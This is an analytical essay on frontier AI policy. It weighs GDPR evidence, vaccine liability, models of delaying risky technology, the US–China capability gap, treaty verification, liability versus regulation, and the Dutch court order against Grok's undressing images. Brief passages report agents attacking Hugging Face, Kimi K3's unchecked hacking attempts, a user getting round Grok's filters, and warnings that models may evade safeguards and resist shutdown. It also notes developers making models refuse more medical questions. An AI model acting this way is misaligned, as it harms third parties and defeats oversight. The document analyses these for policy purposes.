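A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that the study probably overestimates how many apps GDPR removed, because it has no control group. GDPR applies to any app with European users, so there were few unaffected apps to use as a comparison. Other changes in Google's store around the same time could also have removed many apps. However, Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey therefore suggests that GDPR removed some apps, but it isn't evidence that the law removed a third of them.

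The lesson for AI depends on which companies a law covers. A rule that applied to every company using AI could have an effect like GDPR's, because many of those companies are small and nobody can predict which of their products will succeed. The frontier laws cover a few rich companies that would not abandon a model over the cost of a report. But many other companies build products on each model, so a law that delayed one model could delay thousands of products.

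### Rules that redirect research

Regulation can also lead companies to innovate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 58 international studies that, according to the paper, confirms that environmental rules consistently drive innovation. This claim is a version of the Porter hypothesis, the economist Michael Porter's idea that well-designed rules can prompt innovation that repays the cost of complying.

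Studies give some support to that hypothesis's claim that rules prompt new inventions, but economists still dispute whether companies end up better off. Rules may also change the direction of research more than its amount. Europe's carbon market, for example, seems to have led the companies it covered to file more patents on clean technology. A frontier safety law could similarly lead developers to work on better isolation for tests or better ways of detecting deception. That work would be useful even if it slowed progress in other areas.

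*Mutually Assured Deregulation* also notes that companies in a financial scheme raised 15% more funding and were 50% more likely to raise capital. These numbers match a study of Britain's regulatory "sandbox", in which firms test new products under supervision. The figures are weak evidence that ordinary rules help, because the regulator chose the firms and gave them support that others did not get.

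*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) uses 4.7 million patent applications to test whether three European laws, including the AI Act, reduced innovation. In 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act, the number of European AI patents was 97.9% above the average for the previous five years, compared with an increase of 78.6% in the United States. The paper concludes that the Act did not suppress innovation and, combined with public investment, encouraged it.

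That conclusion goes too far. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so the patents cannot show what compliance costs. Much of the research behind patents filed in 2021 also began before the Commission proposed the law. Public spending on AI and regulation rose almost together, with a correlation above 0.95, and Tomić and Dragičević accept that they cannot separate their effects. The study is better evidence against the claim that merely announcing the law drove inventors away.

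The patent study's test of GDPR has a different problem, because a privacy law increases demand for privacy technology. European patents on this technology grew by 22.6%, compared with 47.4% in the United States, but Europe had the faster growth among the more valuable, international patents. These patents could increase while companies that depend on personal data suffer, so the patent study and the studies of start-ups can both be right.

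Tomić and Dragičević also calculate that regulation explains only 1.7% of the difference between European and American research spending as a share of the economy. Industry structure, fragmented capital markets and public research funding each explain much more. The shares add up to about 155%, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but Europe's laws do not explain its whole technology gap.

### What lawsuits cost vaccine makers

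Leaving safety to the courts can also reduce innovation, or even the supply of an existing product. In the early 1980s, American parents began to blame the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for brain damage in their children. They had filed nine product liability suits against its makers between 1978 and 1981, but filed more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the Supreme Court's 2011 opinion in Bruesewitz v. Wyeth.

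Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew from the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine, and health officials advised doctors to postpone some booster doses. The price of a dose rose from less than a dollar in 1982 to more than $11 in 1986.

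The suits may also have rested largely on a mistake. In 2006, researchers tested 14 patients whose brain damage doctors had blamed on vaccination and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. Manufacturers had to pay lawyers and risk losing jury trials years before anyone could do that test. OpenAI faces a similar problem in the suicide cases.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created a fund that compensates people for vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove negligence or a defect. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents per disease it prevents, now pays for the fund. Injured people have to apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer, and since Bruesewitz they cannot sue over a vaccine's design. The fund has paid more than $5 billion since 1988, and manufacturers have faced much less risk from jury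 verdicts.

Vaccines were unusually vulnerable to lawsuits because they earned their makers little compared with the possible damages, and much of their benefit went to people who had not bought them, since vaccinating a child also protects others. A frontier developer is unlikely to abandon its main product over a few dozen suits. It is more likely to make its models refuse more medical questions, which is the danger Ramakrishnan sees in strict liability. A fund financed by a small tax on each subscription might help people with common, moderate injuries, but it could not cover a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

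### When slowing down pays

Even if a safeguard slows innovation, the delay may be worthwhile. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines when an economy should switch to a technology that grows faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. If a disaster occurs, some sectors cannot switch back to the old technology. The longer none occurs, the more confident people become that the new one is safe.

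A sector should switch when the immediate yearly gain exceeds the yearly chance of getting trapped by a disaster, multiplied by the loss if that happens. In symbols, it should switch when

G > μλη × L,

where G is the gain, μ the current belief that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if so, η the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L the value today of all the future losses.

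Suppose a sector produces 100 a year with the old technology and would produce 110 with the new one, so G is 10. After a disaster, the new technology would cause 130 of damage a year, for a net loss of 20. The old technology improves by 1% a year and the new one by 3%, and future amounts are discounted at 5% a year. A trapped sector would lose old production worth 100/(0.05 − 0.01) = 2,500 and suffer net damage worth 20/(0.05 − 0.03) = 1,000, so L is 3,500.

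If μ and λ are both 10% and η is 50%, the chance of getting trapped is 0.5% a year. The expected loss is 17.5, which is more than the gain of 10, so the sector should wait. After about two years without a disaster, the gain has grown to 15 and the expected loss has fallen to 15, so the sector should then switch.

If the new technology improves by 4% a year instead of 3%, the sector should wait about two and a half years before switching to it. The damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities, so faster improvement also makes a disaster more harmful. This result assumes that the damage is larger than everything the new technology produces. If the damage were small or easy to reverse, there would be much less reason to wait.

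In this model, firms switch to the new technology too early if they pay for only part of the damage. A regulator could tax each sector according to the harm it might cause. If that is impractical, it could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen enough. That might mean allowing an AI system to write advertisements long before letting it control a power grid.

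The model also assumes that people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology, which is harder to accept for frontier AI. If people learn mainly by using it, they learn little during a long delay. New models also keep replacing old ones, so two safe years with today's models may reveal little about a much more capable one. Joshua Gans, who also modelled how society learns about a technology's harms, found that in many scenarios liability and other measures taken after harm occurs work better than advance restrictions. His finding is more convincing for harms a developer can correct, such as bad advice from a chatbot, than for harms from a model that anyone can already download.

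In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers a starker choice, in which AI greatly increases growth but might kill everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% yearly risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, it is worth continuing. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12% of consumption, and it is better to stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures to show how much the answer depends on them.

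How long to continue depends on how quickly people lose interest in becoming richer. As they get richer, an extra year of life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, and at some point the risk is no longer worthwhile. The higher the "risk aversion" in this table, the sooner that happens. All three rows assume 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk:

| Risk aversion | Years to continue | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
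|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Few people would knowingly accept the gamble in the first row, which suggests that logarithmic utility, the usual economic assumption behind it, is unsuitable for decisions about extinction. Jones finds one major exception to the caution in the other rows. If AI also helped people live much longer, even cautious people might accept a considerable risk, because they would be trading one risk of death for another.

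In this model, society can only run AI or stop it, and waiting does not make AI safer. A safety rule is usually meant to make AI safer. Neither model includes foreign rivals, who might continue developing AI while one country waits.

A simpler calculation comes closer to the choice that a legislature faces. Suppose the next generation of models would provide $400 billion of benefits a year, and a rule delays it by three months. The public loses $100 billion. The rule is worthwhile if

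reduction in the chance of catastrophe × harm > yearly benefit × years of delay.

The table shows how many percentage points a rule must cut from the chance of a catastrophe to justify its cost. The first row covers a disclosure law that causes no delay but costs five developers $10 million each.

| Cost of the rule | Catastrophe costing $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
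| $50 million of compliance work | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Three-month delay | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| One-year delay | 40 | 4 | 0.4 |

A disclosure law needs to do very little good to justify its cost, but a three-month delay needs a much stronger justification unless the catastrophe it might prevent is enormous. If everyone's life is at stake, $100 trillion is too low an estimate of the loss. At the $10 million per life used in Jones's figures, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 would then be worth $340 billion, enough to justify a delay of about ten months. But nobody can yet measure a change in risk that small, so someone who wanted a delay could always assume that it would reduce the risk by that much.

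The calculation also counts only the risk that the rule removes. If developers spend the three months waiting and then release the same model with the same safeguards, the public loses $100 billion of benefits and faces the same danger three months later.

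## Whether domestic limits shift development abroad

A three-month delay is harder to justify if foreign developers keep working during it. The objection is that Chinese companies already build models close to the frontier and would use the time to catch up and then take the lead. The danger would remain, but it would come from models that American courts and regulators cannot control. David Sacks drew on this argument in July 2026, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3. He thought the United States should not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The judge in Hunt had made a similar point about OpenAI's competitors.

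Whether domestic limits shift development abroad depends on how far behind Chinese developers are, how much they rely on American models and chips, and what their own government requires of them. It also depends on which safeguards the law requires, since many barely slow a developer.

### The size of the gap

Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models, not the one between Chinese and American models, but the two are much the same because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

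The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures the gap between open and closed models by how long ago a closed model first matched the best open one on a fixed set of benchmarks. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Other estimates are slightly higher. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months between January and May. A September report by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put it at 4.4 months.

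The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider for hacking, which matters more for safety than most skills in a general benchmark. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months.

How Kimi K3 compares with American models depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that it had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website or app). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave results from tests by the British and American governments. One test asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the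 engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The strongest models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

The difference was smaller in a November test by the evaluation company Vals, which had models break into simulated corporate networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved 81% of the goals and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download achieved 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

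All these figures have weaknesses. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, which may be why an earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability when progress is fast. On a separate index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored more than ten points below the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Researchers also compare released models, and Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months. The American lead inside the laboratories may therefore be longer than the public figures suggest.

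The most important limitation of the figures is that they cover a period when American developers were still advancing. They show how quickly Chinese developers follow, but not how quickly they would advance if no one were ahead of them.

### What a halt would gain and lose

The table shows how long Chinese developers would take to catch up with American developers if the Americans stopped completely and the Chinese continued at their present speed or more slowly.

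| American lead | Chinese developers keep their full speed | Half speed | Quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |

If American developers halted with a three-month lead, nobody would have a more capable model than today's best American ones until rivals caught up. A halt by one country would therefore postpone the risks of more advanced models. But if rivals continued at full speed, a one-year halt would leave the Americans nine months behind. It also would not remove the risks from models that people can already download.

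American restraint would probably slow Chinese developers too, because they get some of their progress from American companies. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of doing this with an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi thinks distillation clearly explains part of Kimi K3's abilities, but nowhere near all of them.

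Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues that the focus on distillation overlooks the market for training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and the companies behind them later buy the same ones at a steep discount. If the American laboratories stopped buying, the supply of cheap environments would presumably shrink. Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on distillation or on these environments, so it is hard to say which column of the table is most accurate.

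About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. EconoTimes reports that American limits on advanced computing could delay the next model from the Chinese company Z.ai from November into 2027, and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to twelve or more. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot's models would improve at most half as fast.

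The same distribution of chips makes it hard for American developers to escape a domestic law by moving abroad, because even a company that registers a foreign subsidiary within days cannot quickly replace its data centres.

### China's own rules

China had binding rules on generative AI before any American state had a frontier law. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, a developer needs government approval before launching a public chatbot, which is closer to licensing than anything in California, New York or Illinois. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

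These rules mostly concern what a model writes, so a model could pass the required assessments even if it were very good at breaking into foreign computers. The Interim Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid discrimination, privacy violations, and content that undermines state power. A national standard for the assessments calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of those that testers sample.

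The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. The rules therefore largely don't apply when a company trains a model, uses it internally or publishes its weights on a foreign website. According to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, Chinese regulation has so far mainly affected online services inside the country. The report also cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

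In September 2026 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a third version of its AI safety framework, which warned for the first time that the most powerful models may get around their safeguards and resist being shut down. The framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

Some companies have acted voluntarily. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced hacking abilities. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model on its own servers and whether to publish the weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). If a model matches or exceeds the frontier in one of the four areas, the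 company may withhold the weights unless its analysis documents a margin of safety.

DeepSeek compares each new model with the leading closed ones, so if American companies halted, its models would reach the frontier sooner and more of them would face this stricter test. But DeepSeek can change its policy as easily as Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The objection is therefore wrong that China is unregulated, but largely right that no Chinese law would stop a company from training a dangerous model after American companies had stopped.

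### Safeguards that cost little time

The objection is much weaker against most AI laws that American legislatures have passed, because developers can comply with them while they continue training. Winter and Bullock argue that governments can find such policies, which reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, and should avoid overregulating in the short term while they build their capacity to act.

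Security rules may even protect the American lead, because a rival that steals a model's weights catches up at once. Suppose the lead is four months and there is a 20% chance of such a theft this year. The expected loss is 0.8 months, or about 24 days. A security rule that halves the chance of theft saves about 12 days, so it increases the expected lead if it slows the developer by less than that.

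If a licence delays a release but not training, the developer can keep improving its model in private, and rivals cannot distil a model they cannot use. But the developer earns nothing from the model in the meantime, and some customers may switch to a Chinese one. A developer that halts training gives up the lead itself, so the objection applies most strongly to the orders that the nonprofits and the states want from courts.

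### Leverage through markets and chips

A government can apply a rule to every model sold in its territory, as the EU does, instead of only to companies based there. A Chinese developer that wanted European or American customers would then face the same tests and delays as OpenAI. Chinese developers have many users abroad. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers access hundreds of models, seven of the ten most used in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

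Whatever their share of usage, closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. If that is still roughly true, the Chinese developers would lose little money by leaving. They also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a government would have to regulate the companies that host the models. Few users could run Kimi K3 themselves, because it takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs at least eight of the most advanced AI chips. Hosting rules could therefore keep a model of that size away from most businesses, though not from a well-funded criminal group or a foreign army. The United States has not tried such rules, and the White House's voluntary process for reviewing models before release reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

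Export controls on chips directly restrict foreign developers and would lengthen the time for which the United States could safely pause. But they can also provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, warns that a country short of chips will concentrate on better algorithms, which are harder to control. In the extreme case, a Chinese government that expected permanent American military supremacy might consider attacking Taiwan's chip factories. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) also finds that attempts to dominate AI are a poor way to build the trust that an agreement would require.

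### Trading chips for restraint

In his September essay, Amodei proposed holding China back with chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and better security. At the same time, he proposed negotiating a deal with China that would require tests before release, ban uses such as designing biological weapons, and limit how fast AI automates AI research. The two countries could also agree to pause altogether if the risks became too high.

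LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that restricting China's access to chips conflicts with asking it to limit AI development. If China agreed to limit its use of AI to improve algorithms while the United States kept restricting its chips, China would have fewer chips and would have given up its best chance of making up for the shortage. It would do better to refuse and keep looking for a breakthrough. The paper therefore proposes to trade "throttling for pacing", meaning that the United States would let China buy chips on equal terms if China accepted the same limits on development. The United States would keep its restrictions until there was a deal, because otherwise it would have nothing to offer.

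The argument is a good explanation of why China might reject a deal that left it permanently second, but it depends on the assumption that China cares mainly about its position relative to the United States. A government that feared losing control of its own models might accept some disadvantage in return for a slower race, and the warnings in the new Chinese framework suggest that officials have begun to consider that danger. LawAI's terms would also require a large concession from the United States. With equal access to chips, China could catch up or take the lead, and if it later broke the agreement, the United States could stop further deliveries but not recover the chips already in China. Delivering the chips in stages would reduce that risk.

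### Checking that the other side has stopped

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that two rivals will stop only if each can see that the other has stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computation used to train AI. Inspectors would track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. Its proponents believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but would become less effective as AI advances.

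If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A data centre of that size uses tens of megawatts of electricity and is hard to hide. If better methods let a developer reach the same capability with a tenth of the computation, 2,900 chips would be enough, and inspectors would have to find a much smaller building.

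A limit on automated research would be even harder to check. The same chips can switch from serving customers to running experiments within hours, so an inspector would need to know what the models were working on, which each government would want to hide from the other.

LawAI cites the nuclear agreements of the Cold War as a precedent for parity, but the first agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, limited only launchers, which satellites could see. Both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile. A limit on chips could similarly push developers towards better algorithms, so a treaty would need a way to lower its thresholds as methods improved.

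The United States would also have to prove its own restraint, and state disclosure laws give its officials too little information to do so. A domestic law that gave government inspectors access to training plans and computing records would barely slow developers and would produce some of the evidence China would want before stopping.

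## Choosing between courts and regulators, and combining them

Suppose Congress decided that developers need stronger outside control. It would still have to divide the work between courts and regulators. The Harvard law professor Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gave what has become the standard account of how to do this, and a law journal published the final version in 1984. He compared the two on four criteria:

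- Knowledge. If a company understands its risks better than the government does, liability works better, because the company can choose its own precautions.
- Ability to pay. A company that could not pay for its worst accident will do too little to prevent it unless a rule makes it do more.
- Escape from suit. A company will also do too little if its victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because they cannot trace the harm.
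- Administrative cost. Courts have work to do only when someone gets hurt, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful companies too.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts the first three criteria into mathematics. A firm that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x) and would then cause harm h, which differs from firm to firm. The public wants each firm to minimise

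x + p(x) × h.

Under liability, the firm instead minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where q is the chance that its victims sue and y is the most it can pay. It therefore takes too little care if q is below 1 or h is above y. A regulator can demand more, but it does not know each firm's h, so it sets one standard for all of them. That standard asks too much of the least dangerous firms and too little of the most dangerous.

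In Shavell's example, p(x) is e^(−x/10), where x is dollars spent on care, and the harm a firm would cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. Without liability, the best standard would require $86.12 of care. The table shows how liability changes the best standard.

| Most a firm can pay | Chance of suit | Better if used alone | Best standard if firms are also liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
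| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, combining liability and regulation works better than using either alone. The standard can be lower than $86.12 because liability makes the more dangerous firms spend more than the standard requires. In the last row, liability is too weak to make any firm spend more than $86.12, so adding it to regulation achieves nothing.

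Regulation also does better in the model when firms pose similar risks, because one standard then suits them all. This describes frontier AI, where a handful of developers build similar systems. But the regulator in the model knows how much harm firms would cause on average, and nobody knows that for AI catastrophes.

### Three kinds of harm

The criteria give different answers for different harms, even when the same model could cause all of them.

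| | Chatbot injury | Cyberattack | Mass catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The developer | The developer about the model, the government about attackers | Nobody knows enough |
| Can the developer pay? | Usually | Usually, unless the attack spreads through a whole industry | No |
| Can it escape suit? | Sometimes | Often, if criminals used the model | Probably |
| Which is cheaper to run? | Courts, except for simple rules | Unclear | The cost of a regulator is tiny compared with the harm |
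| Better tool | Mostly liability | Both | Regulation |

A developer can test how its chatbot answers distressed users, while a regulator could hardly write a rule for every such conversation. Large developers can afford to compensate the families of individual victims, and the families often have the messages as evidence. Liability is still far from perfect, because the families may fail to prove causation. Regulation is better for precautions that are plainly sensible and the same for everyone, such as pasteurising milk (Shavell's example) or referring users to a crisis line.

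Liability suits cyberattacks by a developer's own agents, while rules on security and access are needed for attacks by other people using its models. Hugging Face knows that OpenAI's own agents attacked it, so it knows whom to sue. When criminals use a model, the victims may never learn which one. The harm can also be spread too thinly for individual lawsuits. An attack that costs a million people $50 each does $50 million of damage, but nobody hires a lawyer over $50, and a class action helps only if the victims can identify the developer.

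No developer could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, and the victims might have no working court in which to sue. The administrative cost of regulation hardly matters at that scale, because an agency costing $100 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points.

The weak point in the case for regulating catastrophic risk is regulators' lack of knowledge. A regulator that sets a poor standard for chatbots can learn from the lawsuits that follow, but there may be no earlier cases to learn from before a catastrophe. Weil treats this ignorance as a reason to put liability first. However, his plan requires near misses to reach court, while a regulator can at least order tests before anything has gone wrong.

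An injunction has features of both tools. It can stop harm before or while it happens, so the defendant's wealth matters less than it does for damages. But the judge, like a regulator, must know enough to decide what to forbid. A case about the chatbot Grok illustrates what a judge may need to know.

### The undressing images made by Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which people can use on his social network, X. Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let users edit images posted on X, and many used it to make people appear undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

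xAI tightened its safeguards before any court ordered it to. According to the judgment of the Amsterdam District Court (2026), the company said it had strengthened its filters against sexual images of children around 4 January. It limited image generation to paying users around 9 January, and on 14 January X announced measures to stop edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Public condemnation was intense, but existing law probably mattered too. IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non-consensual nudes* (2026) reports that xAI blocked users from generating people in revealing clothing in places where that was illegal.

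Two days after X announced these safeguards, The Guardian reported that they still let users turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch centre that fights online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought regulators were too slow. It applied on 19 February and won on 26 March, 35 days later. The European Commission had opened an investigation in January and Ireland's data protection regulator in February, and both were still under way.

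The order bars xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok while it can still produce the forbidden images (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). Legislation followed more slowly.

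| In force | Measure | Days after launch | Maximum penalty | Known change to Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2026 | Amsterdam court order | 87 | €100,000 a day, up to €10m per company | None publicly confirmed |
| 1 August 2026 | Minnesota's ban | 215 | $500,000 per violation | xAI disabled undressing for users in Minnesota |
| 2 December 2026 | EU ban | 338 | €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover, the AI Act's maximum for prohibited practices | Too early to tell |

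The effect of the Dutch order is hard to judge. The director of Offlimits was "100 per cent certain" that the companies would appeal, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Verbod op uitkleedfunctie Grok is baanbrekend, zegt Offlimits*. By early December there appeared to be no public report of an appeal or a penalty payment. xAI may have complied, or Offlimits may not have tried to collect.

The two sides of the case could also read the order's reach differently. Metronieuws.nl's *Rechter verbiedt uitkleedfunctie in chatbot Grok* (2026) reports that the judge declined to impose the worldwide ban the plaintiffs wanted. Offlimits (2026) nevertheless says the order applies everywhere in practice, because Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives. Offlimits has a point, since blocking Dutch users would not stop someone in Brazil from uploading a photograph of a woman in Utrecht.

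The penalty is modest for companies of this size. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) reports that it applies separately to three companies, so all three would reach their caps after 100 days and owe €30 million in total. A company that thought the feature was worth more could pay and keep offering it, although Offlimits could then ask for higher penalties.

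Minnesota's law, which remains in force while xAI challenges it, has the clearest link to a change in the product. But xAI had told the Dutch court that since January it had restricted images of real people in revealing clothing worldwide. Either those restrictions were incomplete or the change in Minnesota added little.

The court was faster than legislators in Minnesota and the EU, but they were making new rules, while the judge only had to enforce Dutch and European law that already prohibited these images. The court was also faster than the regulators that already had powers over X, which is a fairer comparison.

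Legislation covers more companies and more victims than a court order. The Dutch order binds three companies, so a competing app could still offer the same feature. The EU's ban applies to every provider and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. People outside the Netherlands have had to bring their own cases. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*).

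### Why the judge could decide so quickly

The companies told the Amsterdam court that they also wanted to stop such images, so the judge had to decide only whether the safeguards worked, not whether the images were harmful. On 6 March the companies "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok permitted such images. On 9 March Offlimits used one photograph and one prompt to get Grok to make a video undressing a real man. The same day, the companies' lawyers repeated their request for details of how anyone could get round the restrictions. The companies had also argued that a complete guarantee was technically impossible, which the judge found hard to reconcile with their claim that Grok could no longer make sexual images of children.

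Offlimits only had to raise reasonable doubt about the safeguards, not prove how often they failed. The companies then had to show that their measures worked, and they could not. This is closer to the burden of proof in a licensing scheme than to the one Hunt faced in Hawaii. Standing was also a much smaller obstacle, because Dutch law lets a foundation sue in the public interest without naming the people it represents.

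The order was easy to write because the judge could forbid a result and leave the method to xAI. Anyone can check compliance by repeating the test. If the judge was wrong, users lost only an image-editing function in Grok.

A judge asked to halt a future model has none of these advantages. The model does not exist yet, so nobody can test it. The developer disputes that it will be dangerous, and an order to stop building it would also prevent its useful functions.

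Even for existing models, an order like the Dutch one works best when the company can remove the harmful function without removing the rest. xAI's lawyers were probably right that some users will always get round a filter, but the company could avoid the penalty by no longer letting anyone edit pictures of people. A developer could not remove a model's hacking ability in the same way, because finding a software flaw takes much the same skills as repairing it.

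### Breach, compliance and safe harbours

The Dutch judge enforced rules that legislatures had written, and American courts also use statutes when they decide claims for damages. Some of the families suing OpenAI argue that breaking a safety law is negligence in itself. In California, a breach creates a presumption of negligence only if it caused the injury and the law was meant to protect that kind of person from that kind of harm. If a developer skipped a test promised in its safety framework, and the test would have revealed the flaw behind a deadly cyberattack, the victims might meet both conditions. They could not rely on a late incident report, because the injury would already have happened.

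Obeying a statute usually gives a company much less protection. Courts tend to treat safety rules as a minimum, so a jury can consider compliance as evidence of care and still find the company negligent. In Shavell's example, the firm in the first row of his table would cause $100,000 of harm in an accident. The rule requires it to spend $70 on care, but the fear of damages leads it to spend about $89. If compliance were a complete defence, the firm would spend only $70, and an accident would be more than six times as likely. The regulator would then have to raise the standard to $86.12 for every firm.

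A safe harbour is a statute that gives companies such a defence, in full or in part, if they meet stated conditions. Since 2018, for instance, Ohio has offered a defence in data-breach suits to companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard.

The best argument for safe harbours is that juries make mistakes. Suppose a developer has followed every rule and would earn $40 million from a new model, but expects a 10% chance that a jury will wrongly find it careless and award $500 million. Its expected damages are $50 million, so it doesn't release the model, and other people lose the benefits. The larger those benefits, the stronger the case for full protection. If they are smaller, a legislature could instead let people sue but reduce the damages that a compliant developer owes.

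The developer's obligations in return matter at least as much. The RISE Act, a Senate bill that Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would have protected developers from many claims over mistakes made by doctors, lawyers and other professionals who used their AI. In exchange, developers would have had to publish documents about how their models work. Professionals could have used these documents to decide when to trust a model, but the bill would not have required the model to be safe.

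Under the American frontier laws, a safe harbour for developers that follow their own safety frameworks would let each developer write its own legal defence. A safe harbour would make sense only if another body set the standard and could raise it quickly when a new danger appeared.

### Reports and lawsuits

Regulators' files can become evidence against developers. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, but that does not by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy during a lawsuit. A developer that expects this has a reason to report as little as possible, much as liability can discourage it from investigating.

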